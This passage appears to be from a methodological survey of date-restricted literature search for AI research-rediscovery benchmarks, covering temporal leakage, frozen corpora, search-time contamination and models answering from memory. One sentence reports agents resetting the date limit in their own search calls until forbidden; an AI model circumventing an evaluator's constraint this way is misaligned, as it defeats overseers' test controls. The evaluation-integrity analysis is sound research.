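Giving the judges five abstracts of related work from before the submission deadline helped some of them, by at most 16 points, and made little difference to others. Search could also mislead a judge in either direction. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, then called it unoriginal after receiving separate papers on each concept. In another case, a judge correctly identified an unoriginal idea as a combination of known parts, but called it novel when the papers it received didn't include that combination.

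Sternlicht and colleagues also tried a more powerful judge, GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches. They set a search cutoff of 1 March 2025, about six months before the submission deadline, and told the judge to ignore the idea's own preprint if it came up. Judging ideas one at a time, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.78 out of 1, which was 0.11 below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts. They conclude that weak search doesn't explain why related work helped so little.

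Memory could have affected this comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated knowledge cutoff is 16 February 2026, three months after the ICLR reviews went online, so its training data, unlike that of the other six judges, may include the papers behind the novel ideas. If it remembered those papers, it could have judged the ideas old despite the search limit and scored lower as a result. A recall probe on the 154 novel ideas would help test this by showing whether the judge more often rejected the ones it remembered.

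## How date-restricted literature search works and where it leaks

The agents in IdeaTaste and the models in Zyskind's test on new conference papers used date-restricted search. Temporal leakage happens when information from after the cutoff date reaches the agent anyway. This can happen because a document has the wrong date or was edited after that date. Even if every document is correctly dated and unchanged, information can leak if the search tool uses later knowledge to rank results.

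### From query to result

The invented paper from the first section was posted on 10 March 2026, and its method builds on preprints from 15 January and 20 February. Suppose a benchmark builder sets the search limit to 1 March, and the agent searches for ways to train language models on fewer examples. The tool should return both preprints and nothing about the target paper.

The builder first needs a collection of papers. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) runs one that, by its own count, has more than 225 million papers, with the full text of more than 12 million. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a later one, uses a much smaller collection of titles and abstracts. With the date limit, a typical search covers about 190,000 papers.

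Date-restricted search needs a date for every paper, ideally the day its first version became public. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) has agents analyse public data to reach the findings of recent biomedical studies. Li and colleagues looked up when each study first appeared on a preprint server, on the journal's website or in print, and excluded 95 candidates that had earlier preprints.

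BioStudyBench's tools send the date limit with each query to databases such as PubMed, then check the date of every record returned. Li and colleagues added the second check because a database may give 1 January as a paper's date when it has only the year. Ai2's tool reference describes the same rule for its index. If the record for the invented target paper gave only "2026", the index would date the paper to 1 January, and it would pass a limit of 1 March. It is safer to assume the latest date consistent with the record, in this case 31 December, although this would also hide papers that did appear in January.

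The tool should also block the target paper by its identifiers, in case its date is wrong. BioStudyBench's blocklist for each task contains the paper's DOI (a permanent identifier for publications), its numbers in two medical databases and the publisher's web addresses. Blocking one record may not be enough, because an index can hold several records of the same paper. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) describes agents built for a paper-finding test that uses Ai2's index. In 38 of the test's queries, the user wants one particular paper, and for four of these the answer key lists two or three duplicate records. The tool should therefore compare titles and authors too.

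The tool ranks the remaining papers by how well they fit the query and returns some text from each, such as the abstract or a passage. It also logs the query, the results and the papers it removed, so that the builder can check for leaks. The log should include searches that found nothing. Borthwick found that Ai2's keyword search returned no papers when the query was worded as a request for research on a topic, but worked normally when the query was just the topic. An agent could take the empty result as a sign that nobody had studied the topic.

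In short pseudocode, the procedure is:

```
search(query, limit, blocked):
    candidates = collection.find(query, before = limit)
    results = []
    for paper in candidates:
        date = first public date, or the latest day it could be
        if date >= limit: skip
        if paper matches an identifier, title or address in blocked: skip
        version = newest stored version dated before limit
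        if there is no such version: skip
        add title, authors and text of version to results
    rank results using only information from before limit
    log query, candidates, results and reasons for skipping
    return results
```

Choosing the date limit also takes judgement. *ScholarCatalyst* excludes papers published after the one whose inspirations the agent must find, aiming to offer only the literature available when that project began. But a project begins months before its paper comes out. In the invented example, the authors may have settled on their method in November, and another team could have posted a similar idea in February. An agent that found the February paper would have had help the authors lacked, even though every date was correct.

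### Three ways to build the tool

Builders can use an ordinary web search engine, an index of scholarly papers, or a frozen corpus, which is a stored collection that the agent searches instead of the live web.

| Build | Where the date comes from | How later information gets in | Main drawback for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search engine with a date operator | The engine's record of the page, or the page's own label | Pages change after their stated date | It may read the answer without looking for it |
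| Scholarly index with a date field | The paper's publication record | Revised papers, incomplete dates, lists of later citing papers | It can't search most code, blogs and talks |
| Frozen corpus | Publication records, or the day the builder saved each copy | Copies saved after the limit, or ranking by a newer search engine | It can't read anything the builder didn't save |

A web search engine is the easiest to set up, because engines such as Google already accept a date limit in the query. It also reaches code and blog posts that the human authors could have read. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave agents this kind of search to complete the abstracts of scientific papers. The agents' performance depended on the dates the search tool allowed.

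Freezing a corpus ensures that every agent searches the same documents, but those documents can still contain text written after the date limit. Suppose a builder downloads a set of abstracts in September and keeps those of papers dated before March. If an author rewrote the abstract of a January paper in June, the corpus contains the June text under the January date. A builder can rule this out only by using copies saved before the limit, and one who starts work after the target paper appears may not have any.

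A frozen corpus can leave out features that leak later papers. *ScholarCatalyst* has no links from papers to those that cite them, so an agent can't follow citations forward in time. One of its agents gets the corpus as monthly text files and searches them by matching word patterns. With files like these, a builder can withhold the later months and needs a search-time filter only for papers from the month containing the date limit.

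### How AstaBench limits dates

Ai2's literature tools are an example of a scholarly index with a date field. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025) is a suite of 11 benchmarks of scientific work, several of which require literature search. Agents get eight tools for tasks such as searching by topic, finding a title, listing an author's papers and following citations. The tools return only papers from before a date set for each benchmark: 17 October 2024 for questions about biology papers, 1 May 2025 for long answers about computer science and 1 June 2025 for finding papers.

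Bragg and colleagues set these dates to match when they created the benchmarks. An agent tested in 2027 should search the same literature as one tested in 2025, or it might find relevant papers that aren't in the answer key. The dates keep scores comparable, but they don't hide a target paper. A builder could use the same tools for rediscovery by setting a separate limit for each target. AstaBench doesn't do this. Its tasks that take an agent through a whole research project provide a code notebook but no date-limited literature search.

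Ai2's search tools handle date limits differently, which matters when a builder calls them directly. The topic search filters by publication date and includes the last day of the range, so a limit of "up to 2026-03" would cover all of March and let the invented target paper through. The full-text passage search instead filters by the date a paper entered the index, and it excludes the chosen day.

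These two kinds of date can differ for the same paper. If the preprint from 20 February entered the index on 3 March, the topic search would show it under a limit of 1 March and the passage search would hide it. If a paper entered as a preprint in January but its record now carries a July conference date, the topic search would hide it under the same limit and the passage search would show it. The date of entry is safer for keeping later papers out, because a paper can't enter an index before it exists, but it also hides some papers that the human authors could have read.

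A restricted tool is of little use if the agent also has an unrestricted one. According to the documentation for Ai2's *AstaBench*, if a developer adds a search tool with the same name as a restricted one, the software keeps the restricted version by default. Developers may still add other search tools, but the leaderboard labels those entries to show it. Borthwick barred the agents from calling the public version of the same paper database, which has no date limit. BioStudyBench instead turns off web search and limits the network access of an agent's programs to approved sites that supply data and software.

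### Leaks that come with papers

A preprint server can hold several versions of a paper under one identifier. Suppose a revised version of the 15 January preprint, posted on 5 April, compares its results with the target paper's and adds two sentences explaining the target's method. If the index stores the newest text under the original date, the agent gets a description of that method from a document dated about six weeks before the limit. Filtering on the first public date can't catch this, so the pseudocode also checks the date of the text. Ai2's reference accepts identifiers for particular versions of a preprint but doesn't specify which version's text the search returns.

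An index may merge a paper's conference version with its preprint and keep the later date, in which case the tool hides a paper that was already public. If the index instead keeps two records, the tool may hide one and return the other. A builder should date a target paper by its earliest copy, since the conference date can be months too late, as it was for some of ResearchGym's papers.

Citations can lead an agent to the target paper. The invented paper cites both earlier preprints, so a full list of papers citing either one includes it by title. Borthwick found this gap in AstaBench, which filters its other search results by date but not its lists of citing papers. According to Ai2's reference, the citation tool accepts its own date range, so the gap is probably easy to close.

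Two other lookups have no date option in that reference, so a builder who uses them directly has to filter the results. One retrieves a paper by its identifier. An agent that remembered the target paper's identifier from training could request the paper without searching. The other finds an author by name and can list all of that author's papers. If the target shares an author with one of the earlier preprints, looking up that author would reveal the target's title.

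Citation counts leak less, but they can still steer an agent. On 1 March 2026 the January preprint would have had few citations, if any. By September it might have 300, while most other preprints from the same week have two or three. An agent that sees the current counts learns which idea people went on to use. Short summaries that an index adds to its records can have a similar effect if a person or language model wrote them after the date limit and described the paper in terms that became common later.

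Code repositories and project pages change more often than papers do. An abstract from January may link to a page that now lists follow-up work, and an agent with web access can open that page. BioStudyBench lets its agents use the Wayback Machine, an archive with dated copies of web pages. A copy from before the date limit avoids the problem, if one exists.

### What an audit of web search found

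The best measurements of temporal leakage come from forecasting research. To test a forecaster quickly, researchers ask about events whose outcomes they already know and limit its search to pages from before each question opened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo enforce that limit.

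One study used 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with 10 to 20 searches and about 100 collected pages per question. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions. A language model then rated each page from 0 to 4 by how much later information it revealed, with 3 meaning a major clue and 4 meaning the answer.

| Questions with at least one page that revealed | Google | DuckDuckGo |
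|---|---|---|
| A major clue or the answer | 71% | 81% |
| The answer | 41% | 55% |

About a third of all pages contained some information from after the date limit. The model's ratings are reasonably reliable. On 134 pages that people also rated, the model gave the same score 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as equal, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

El Lahib and colleagues identified four ways in which later information got through. First, some pages had been updated after they were published. One search about North Korean missile launches, limited to before November 2021, returned a 2017 database to which its owners had added launches up to 2023. Second, some pages showed new headlines beside an old article. A 2016 article appeared next to a link about a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. Third, some pages had false dates. One was marked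 as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Fourth, a page could reveal an answer by leaving something out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, so a reader could infer that none had happened by 2024.

To see how much these leaks affect a score, they gave the same language model different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions and measured its forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

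| What the model could read | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No pages | – | 0.244 |
| Pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with a major clue or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Leaky pages improved the score from 0.24 to 0.108 (lower is better; the study's abstract gives 0.10). More than 70 clean pages hardly improved it, so almost all of the apparent benefit of search on these questions came from leaks. The experiment overstates the average effect, though, because it included only questions for which at least one Google page gave the answer, and because it showed the model the leaky pages without the clean ones around them. With 4.8 leaky pages in about 100, an agent that opened ten at random would have roughly a 39% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.952¹⁰). Real agents choose pages that look relevant,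 which probably raises the chance.

Checking dates a second time helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the date limit in each search query, then removed any page whose publication date was missing, unreadable or too late. They compared 200 forecasting runs with these rules to 200 without them.

| Runs in which the agent saw | Without date controls | With both controls |
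|---|---|---|
| A page dated on or after the limit | 181 | 0 |
| Later information in a page with an earlier date | 101 | 23 |

The count of zero leaks follows from the design, because Cai and colleagues used the same date field to remove pages and to count leaks. The 23 runs are more informative because they show that later information still got through in more than one run in ten, on pages whose stated dates were acceptable.

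### Old documents in a newer order

Even if every page is old and unchanged, the ranking can leak later information, because the search engine ranks old pages using data collected up to today. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. One of the top results was an article about how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date unless one knows about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

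The same thing could happen with papers. Before SDPO appeared in January 2026, a search engine probably wouldn't have ranked older work on training a student model to match a teacher highly for a query about learning from error messages. An engine trained on later papers might put that work at the top. Every paper in the results would predate SDPO, but their order would point the agent towards the missing part of the method. Paleka and colleagues give examples of biased rankings but don't report how often they occur, so it isn't clear how much this would raise an agent's score.

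They suggest two remedies. The first is to rank documents with TF-IDF, which counts the words a query and a document share and gives more weight to rare ones. The second is to use a language model from before the date limit to compare the meanings of the query and document. Either may return less relevant results than a current search engine. TF-IDF, for instance, could miss a paper that describes the right idea in different words.

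Agents in FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future*, a forecasting benchmark that El Lahib and colleagues describe, can read only pages saved before each question's outcome was known. This prevents leaks through later edits, but the system ranks the pages with live Google search, so present-day knowledge can still affect which ones an agent reads first. The developers acknowledge this. A frozen corpus needs an equally old ranking method to reproduce what a search would have returned at the time.

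### Which of these leaks affect a paper index

The 71% and 81% figures are for news-related questions on the open web, and a paper index should leak less often. Most papers change little after publication, whereas many websites automatically add new headlines to old articles. Thousands of pages also report the outcome of a public event, but at first only a few documents describe a new method.

Revised papers can leak later information much as changed web pages do, and records that give only the year can cause problems similar to false dates. Lists of citing or related papers can also leak later information, like the headlines beside an old article, if the tool returns them. Leaks through omission should matter less, because an unrevised paper from 2024 can't reveal what did or didn't happen in 2026. Ranking bias affects any index that uses current citation counts or a recently trained model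 to rank results.

These leaks probably get worse with time. In the audit, 46% of Google pages contained later information when the date limit was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. Older pages had had longer to change. A paper index should also leak more over time, because authors revise their preprints and more papers cite the target. BioStudyBench ran its tests within a few months of its target studies' publication, so such traces had little time to build up. A builder who reuses the same tasks two years later should check the search tool again.

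Even a low rate of leakage can seriously undermine a research benchmark, because a single abstract can give an agent the entire idea it is supposed to find. In forecasting, one unclear clue may only lead the forecaster to adjust a probability.

### When the search returns the answer key

The two studies of search-time contamination introduced earlier measured how often agents find a test's own answers. Neither used research tasks, but both show what happens when the collection being searched contains the answers. Han and colleagues found copies of the answers for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), about 1% in SimpleQA (short factual questions), and 2% to 4% in GPQA (science questions).

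In one experiment, limiting Perplexity's search to pages from before each test's release lowered its accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, though accuracy stayed well above the level without any search. Accuracy on GPQA barely changed. Later pages had therefore raised accuracy on the first two tests, possibly because they contained copies or discussions of the questions. Their real contribution could be larger than the drop, because Perplexity's filter depends on the dates that pages supply and may let through undated pages.

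*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* looked for leaked answers on many more sites, using six sets of medical questions. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, found explicit answers to almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, the most affected set. On MedQA, another of the sets, it had the right answer in 8% of cases just before it found a leak and in 90% just after. The study estimates that contamination raised overall scores by up to 4%.

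Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search, but it scored 97% without it, so finding the answers could hardly raise its score. On research benchmarks, agents usually score far below the published result, so an agent that found the target paper could gain much more.

Another agent, Valyu Deep Research, appears to search selected sources such as PubMed rather than the general web. It found no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions, which come from medical exams, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of PubMed papers. Searching a scholarly index instead of the web avoids exam websites and copied datasets, but a research benchmark's answers are in the papers, so the index still needs a date limit and a blocklist.

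### Checking the tool for leaks

BioStudyBench logged 17,429 tool calls, and none of the 8,071 records they returned had a date after the limit. This confirms that the filter worked as intended, but the text could still have contained later information, because a revised paper with an old date would have passed both the filter and this check. Li and colleagues acknowledge that date filters can't guarantee that answers are absent.

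Their audit after each run is a more independent test, because it uses two other databases, Europe PMC and Crossref, to check every paper the agent encountered. It flags any that first became public after the date limit, including papers the agent cited without retrieving. If one of these unretrieved papers appeared after the limit and the log contains no other source for it, the agent probably remembered it from training. The log can therefore provide evidence of both search leaks and model memory.

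To find revised papers, someone has to read the text the tool returned. A small sample can give false confidence. If a builder reads 200 randomly chosen passages and finds no later information, as many as 1.5% of passages could still plausibly contain some (3 divided by 200, a standard approximation for the upper limit). At that rate, an agent that read 100 passages would have about a 78% chance of seeing at least one leak.

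Deliberately searching for the target paper is a quicker way to find the worst leaks. Before the agent starts, the builder can use the tool to search for the paper's title, authors and method name, then look up the papers that the target cites. In the invented example, searching for everything that cites the 15 January preprint would show whether the tool filters its citation lists.

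## What date-restricted search gives a research agent and what it costs

Building and checking a search tool takes work that a benchmark builder could avoid by giving the agent no search. The main reason to provide search is that a model trained well before the target paper, which is the cleanest kind to test, is also out of date. ResearchGym's newest target paper went online on 9 June 2025, so it could draw on about eight months of research published after GPT-5's stated cutoff of 30 September 2024. In each of the areas IdeaTaste covers, more than a thousand new papers appeared in eight months.

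Searching literature up to a date before the target paper fills that gap. It also puts models with different cutoffs on more equal terms. Suppose a builder uses the invented paper from 10 March 2026 to test Model A, whose cutoff is 31 December 2025, and Model C, whose cutoff is 30 June 2025. Without search, Model A may know six more months of the field's literature than Model C. With a search limit of 1 March, both can read the same papers. Model A keeps some advantage because it already knows things that Model C must think to look up. Search also can't make either model comparable with Model B, which may remember the target paper.

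Results from IdeaTaste and AgentIdeaBench suggest that access to more literature is not enough to produce better ideas. The better argument for date-restricted search is that it makes a low score easier to interpret, because the agent could have found the papers the authors read.

### No search, live search or a frozen corpus

A builder has three main options, and each gives up something.

| | No search | Live search with the target blocked | Frozen corpus |
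|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Low, since researchers don't work from memory alone | High; includes code, blogs and software documentation | Fairly high for papers, low for everything else |
| Fairness | Favours models with later cutoffs | Narrows the gap, but two models tested months apart may get different results | Narrows the gap, with the same documents for every model |
| Leakage | None through search | High without a date filter, and still considerable with one | Low if the builder saved the text before the search limit |
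| Cost | None | Easy to set up, with a charge for searches and a blocklist to maintain | Expensive to build and store, cheap to search afterwards |
| Repeatability | High | Low | High |

Blocking only the target paper is not enough, because later papers describe it. One of ResearchGym's targets, a method called SD-LoRA for teaching an image classifier new categories without losing the old ones, had 24 citations by October 2025. Garikaparthi and colleagues blocked 34 web addresses connected with that paper, but an agent without a date filter could still have read the papers citing it. A date filter on web search hides most of them, though El Lahib and colleagues' audit of news questions shows how much such filters miss.

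A frozen corpus also lets evaluators give an agent recent literature without giving it access to the live internet. Owen and Bye, for example, could have stored a set of papers inside InnovationEval's offline sandbox. But the builder has to guess in advance what the agent will need. An agent that hits a software error needs the program's documentation, which a collection of papers won't contain. Garikaparthi and colleagues worried that even their date filter might hide documentation the agents needed for debugging, but they saw no case of this.

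For most rediscovery tasks, a frozen corpus of papers plus a fixed copy of the relevant software documentation looks like the best compromise. Live search makes more sense for a quick one-off test soon after the target paper appears, when few other pages describe it.

### Choosing the search limit

The latest defensible limit lets the agent read everything up to the day before the target paper appeared. The earliest limit is the month in which the authors began their project. To compare the two, we can suppose that the authors in the invented example start work on 1 November 2025, and that another team posts a very similar method on 27 February 2026, less than two weeks before the authors post their paper.

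| Search returns documents dated before | Preprint of 15 January | Preprint of 20 February | Similar method of 27 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2025, when the project began | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| 1 February 2026 | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| 21 February 2026 | Visible | Visible | Hidden |
| 10 March 2026, when the target appeared | Visible | Visible | Visible |

With the latest limit, the agent could copy the idea from the paper of 27 February. Even the limit of 1 March, which looked ideal in the first section, would allow that paper. Near-simultaneous papers like this are probably common in machine learning, where many teams work on the same problems.

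The earliest limit, by contrast, excludes both preprints that the authors built on, so the agent has to invent part of what they could read. It also defeats the tool's main purpose for Model A, whose training data runs to December. Searching papers from before November could fill in details that the model reproduces only partly from its training, but it would add almost nothing new.

In this example the best limit is 21 February, the day after the last paper that the method builds on came out. A builder can look for that date in the target's reference list, but authors often add citations to similar recent work just before they post a paper, so the newest reference may be the one the agent shouldn't see. Someone who knows the field has to separate the references the authors used from those they added for completeness. Asking the authors when they settled on the method would be more reliable.

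If the search includes everything in the field up to 20 February, the two preprints appear among hundreds of other papers, as they did for the authors. If the limit were 1 November and the two preprints were added by hand, they would be the only papers from 2026 that the agent saw, and it could tell from their dates alone that they were important.

When the right date is unclear, the builder can run the task twice with different limits. If an agent scores about the same with limits of 21 February and 10 March, the choice hardly matters. If it scores much higher with the later limit, the builder should be able to find the paper responsible in the search log.

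### How ResearchGym limited its agents

Garikaparthi and colleagues built ResearchGym, released in February 2026, by starting with 1,387 papers from four leading 2025 conferences. A language model extracted facts such as the computing power each study needed, filters cut the list to 90, and the researchers chose five by hand. To avoid papers that models might have seen in training, they used only conferences that published their proceedings after January 2025, then checked when each paper had first appeared as a preprint.

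The agents had web search, access to the Semantic Scholar database, and accounts for downloading models and datasets. Of the 160 blocked addresses, 57 were on the preprint server arXiv and 31 were on mirror and archive sites.

The main text puts the date filter's limit in October 2024, but the appendix on the agents' tools gives 31 December 2024. With the October limit, search did little to bring GPT-5 up to date, since it added at most about a month of literature that the model could not have trained on. With the December limit, search added three months, but two of the target papers were already online by then, and only the blocklist hid them. With either limit, the agent couldn't find work from at least the last five months before the June papers appeared. A separate limit for each target would have kept the target papers out of the search results without excluding so much of the work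 that came before them.

The table shows GPT-5's score on each task, where 1 equals the target paper's result. In the last column, the agent also got a short description of the paper's central idea.

| Task | Target first online | Average of three runs | Best of three runs | One run with the idea supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images and text | 21 October 2024 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Reusing past experience in reinforcement learning | 23 October 2024 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
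| Learning new image categories | 22 January 2025 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 5 June 2025 | 0.64 | 1.07 | No valid result |
| Splitting up materials science text | 9 June 2025 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |

Scores just below 1 are less impressive than they look. On the task with new image categories, the best older method already reached about 0.99, and the agent had its code. The agent beat the older methods only on the time-series task, where it did better than the target paper on one measure (0.589 against 0.463) and worse on the other (0.525 against 0.602).

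That success probably didn't come from memory or search leaks. The paper appeared eight months after GPT-5's stated cutoff and at least five months after the search limit, and the agent's method differed from the paper's. There is also no sign that the agent looked up the two October 2024 papers, which were the most exposed, and it did worse than the older methods on both.

GPT-5 made little use of the tool. The instructions told it to survey the literature before settling on an idea, but Garikaparthi and colleagues found that agents rarely did. In all of the more than 20 runs they examined on the task with new image categories, the agents combined low-rank adapters (small sets of added parameters) with a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for earlier categories. The task description suggested low-rank adapters, so the agents weren't solely responsible for that choice. But when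 their first results were poor, they adjusted settings instead of looking for another approach.

The last column shows roughly how much better reading could have helped. Supplying the central idea should help more than any search of earlier papers, because those papers don't contain it. Yet the average rose only from 0.39 to 0.53, counting the missing result as zero. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out an idea limited the agent more than finding one. The gains differed widely between tasks. The idea seems to have helped a great deal with materials science text, but on the reinforcement learning task the agent understood the idea and its program never produced the data needed for training. With one run per task, chance could explain much of this.

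Choosing papers published after a model's training cutoff also protects a benchmark only until newer models come out. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, and both models came out months after all five papers. Claude Code's search excluded the blocked addresses but had no date filter. Claude Code scored 0.985 on the task with new image categories, about the level of the best older method, so the score doesn't suggest copying. A much higher score from a newer model would be hard to interpret, because it could reflect copying.

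### When the limit works and the model answers from memory

An agent whose search finds nothing can fall back on what it remembers. Xian and Cui saw this in their abstract-completion test, which used papers about scientific breakthroughs. They removed half the words from each abstract and set the search's date limit before or after the paper's publication. The score measures how close the restored abstract is in meaning to the original, with 1 for a perfect match. The abstracts with gaps already scored 0.66.

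| Model | Papers from 2003, range over three search limits | Papers from 2015, range over three search limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.68–0.76 | 0.66–0.78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.83–0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91–0.94 | 0.91–0.93 |

Changing the limit affected the weakest model most. GPT-4o scored above 0.9 with every limit, either because it could infer the missing words from the remaining ones or because it remembered the research. All three models came out years after the papers, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. When Xian and Cui removed three quarters of the words, the limit affected GPT-4 Turbo more, and its scores on the 2003 papers ranged from 0.71 to 0.83.

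In one run, the abstract concerned the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans that became widely known around 2010, and the search covered only pages from before 2008. The agent found nothing useful, reasoned that the work was not yet known at that date, and filled the gaps from memory. The later discovery therefore reached the answer even though the date limit had worked as intended.

Xian and Cui also noticed that agents tended to reset the date in their search calls, and had to add an instruction forbidding it. An instruction is a weak safeguard for a benchmark, so the builder should set the date in the software that runs the search, where the agent can't change it.

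### Whether agents can find the right papers

A search tool helps only if the agent can find relevant papers with it. *AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 1,000 questions about computer science papers. Agents searched more than three million full-text papers.

In 600 of the questions, the agent has to identify a single paper from obscure details, or recognise that no such paper exists. One question describes a paper in which an algorithm measures dissimilarity using a shape with sides of length one, and in which three components account for about a third of the variance. It also vaguely describes an earlier preprint by one of the authors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the models that used this collection, at 9.39%.

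The other 400 questions ask for every paper that meets several conditions. Like IdeaTaste's citation score, the score is the number of papers shared by the agent's list and the correct list, divided by the number of papers on either list. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, averaging 9.31%.

These scores date from April 2026, and newer models probably do better. Even in April, the best complete system may have scored well above these. OpenAI's Deep Research, which used its own search, identified 11 of 50 randomly sampled papers (22%), although with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%.

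The scores also understate how useful search would be in a research task. Xiong and colleagues deliberately left a paper's main claims and contributions out of their questions, and reworded the remaining clues to defeat keyword searches. An agent looking for ways to train language models on fewer examples can search for that directly, and the relevant preprints will probably have those words in their abstracts. The second type of question is closer to a literature review, and the agents' habits there are more worrying. GPT-5.4 stopped after fewer than four rounds on average and missed relevant papers, while Claude Opus 4.6 continued for 27 and kept too many papers that didn't meet the conditions.

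Searching longer improved results but took a lot of time. Opus 4.6 averaged almost 11 minutes per single-paper question, while GPT-5.4 scored 7.44% in 73 seconds. Ten searches at Opus's pace would take nearly two hours of a 12-hour ResearchGym run. The text an agent reads also fills its context, the limited amount of material it can consider at once. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that GPT-5 forgot and invented more as its context grew, so they had it write a summary and start afresh at about 140,000 tokens.

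Searching a fixed collection instead of the web need not give worse results. Across four models, accuracy on single-paper questions averaged 5.42% with the collection and 3.97% with open web search. On questions that ask for a set of papers, the averages were 7.87% and 5.08%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a fixed collection, because the agents could also search the papers' full text there, and Xiong and colleagues had used the same collection to write and check the single-paper questions. Still, the results suggest that a builder can give up the live web without losing much ability to find papers.

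### Whether agents look without being told

An agent that can find a paper on request may not realise, without being asked, that there may be something to find. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) measured this difference using people who had recently died or left office. One direct question asks whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, is alive. The matching indirect request asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book about programming languages. An agent gets it right if it doesn't recommend Hoare.

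Each event happened after the tested model's stated knowledge cutoff. Phukan and colleagues also kept only requests for which the model recommended the person in all three attempts without search. If the model left the person out when it had search, it had probably found the event.

When asked directly, most agents almost always found out about a death. With their developers' own search tools, the median drop from direct to indirect questions about deaths was 27.5 percentage points at high reasoning effort and 40.5 points at low effort. The drops were smaller for people who had left office, at 15.0 points with high effort and 18.7 with low, possibly because models treat officeholding as likely to change and so check it more often.

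To find out why agents failed, Phukan and colleagues gave them all the same search tool and recorded every query. In the cases involving deaths, at least three quarters of the failures came from runs with no search that could have revealed the death. This held for 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, even though the agents were told to search before answering questions that might depend on recent events. More reasoning effort helped mainly by making them search. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the indirect questions rose from 35.5% to 94.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 60% and, even at high effort, made no search for 23% of the requests.

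A rediscovery task is more like the indirect request, because the agent has to beat an existing method and isn't told that someone posted a useful preprint in January. Model A, trained up to December, doesn't remember the preprint, so its memory can't prompt a search for it. The comparison with deaths is imperfect, since any researcher knows that new papers keep appearing, and an agent may know this too. But GPT-5's behaviour in ResearchGym suggests that agents neglect the literature even when instructed to read it.

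A builder can borrow the paired questions to find out what went wrong. After the run, the builder gives a fresh session of the same agent the same search tool and asks it directly to list recent methods for training on fewer examples. If it finds the January preprint straight away, the tool works and the original agent didn't look. If it doesn't, the problem is in the tool or in the agent's queries.

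### Separating search skill from inventiveness

When an agent can search the literature, its score reflects both how well it finds and reads papers and how well it develops something new from them. This is fine for judging the agent as a complete researcher, since human researchers need both skills, but it is a problem when the goal is to find out whether a model can invent a method.

Running each agent with and without the search tool shows what search adds. A third condition, in which the builder supplies the relevant papers directly, shows how much an agent could gain from perfect search. The scores below are invented, and each is the share of the target paper's improvement over older methods that the agent achieved.

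| Condition | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 6% | 16% |
| Date-restricted search | 20% | 20% |
| Relevant papers supplied | 22% | 34% |

The two agents look equally good if we compare only their scores with search. The other rows show that Agent 1 relies heavily on the literature and finds nearly all the help it can use, gaining 14 of a possible 16 points. Agent 2 does better without search and would make better use of the papers if it had them, but it gains only 4 of a possible 18 points because it doesn't find them. Better search training could therefore improve Agent 2 considerably but would barely help Agent 1.

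The first row of the comparison favours models with later cutoffs, because an agent without search can still use the literature its model remembers. The third row can overstate an agent's ability, because two preprints picked from hundreds are a hint about where to find the idea. Mixing them with other papers from the same weeks would weaken that hint.

The larger difficulty is the number of runs needed to measure the effect of search. Garikaparthi and colleagues varied the agent's budget, its software and the hints it received, but not its access to search. On the task with new image categories, GPT-5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.39 over three runs. With three runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.32, so a gain of 0.3 from search would be indistinguishable from chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 30 runs per condition.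 At ResearchGym's limits of 12 hours and $10 per run, comparing search with no search on that one task could take 720 hours of computing and $600 in model fees.

Tests that score only a written idea are much cheaper to repeat, so a builder could run them hundreds of times to measure the effect of search. But they leave out the programming and experiments, where an agent might search for a fix or a better technique after its first attempt fails.

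## Ways to deal with the memory that search limits cannot remove

Even a perfect search limit leaves a model's memory in place. Wen and colleagues dropped the papers that a model described too well, but this method catches only the memory that a recall probe can detect. Evaluators have therefore tried telling models to ignore what they learned after a certain date, asking questions that nobody has publicly answered, replacing old target papers with newer ones, and training models only on older text.

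### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

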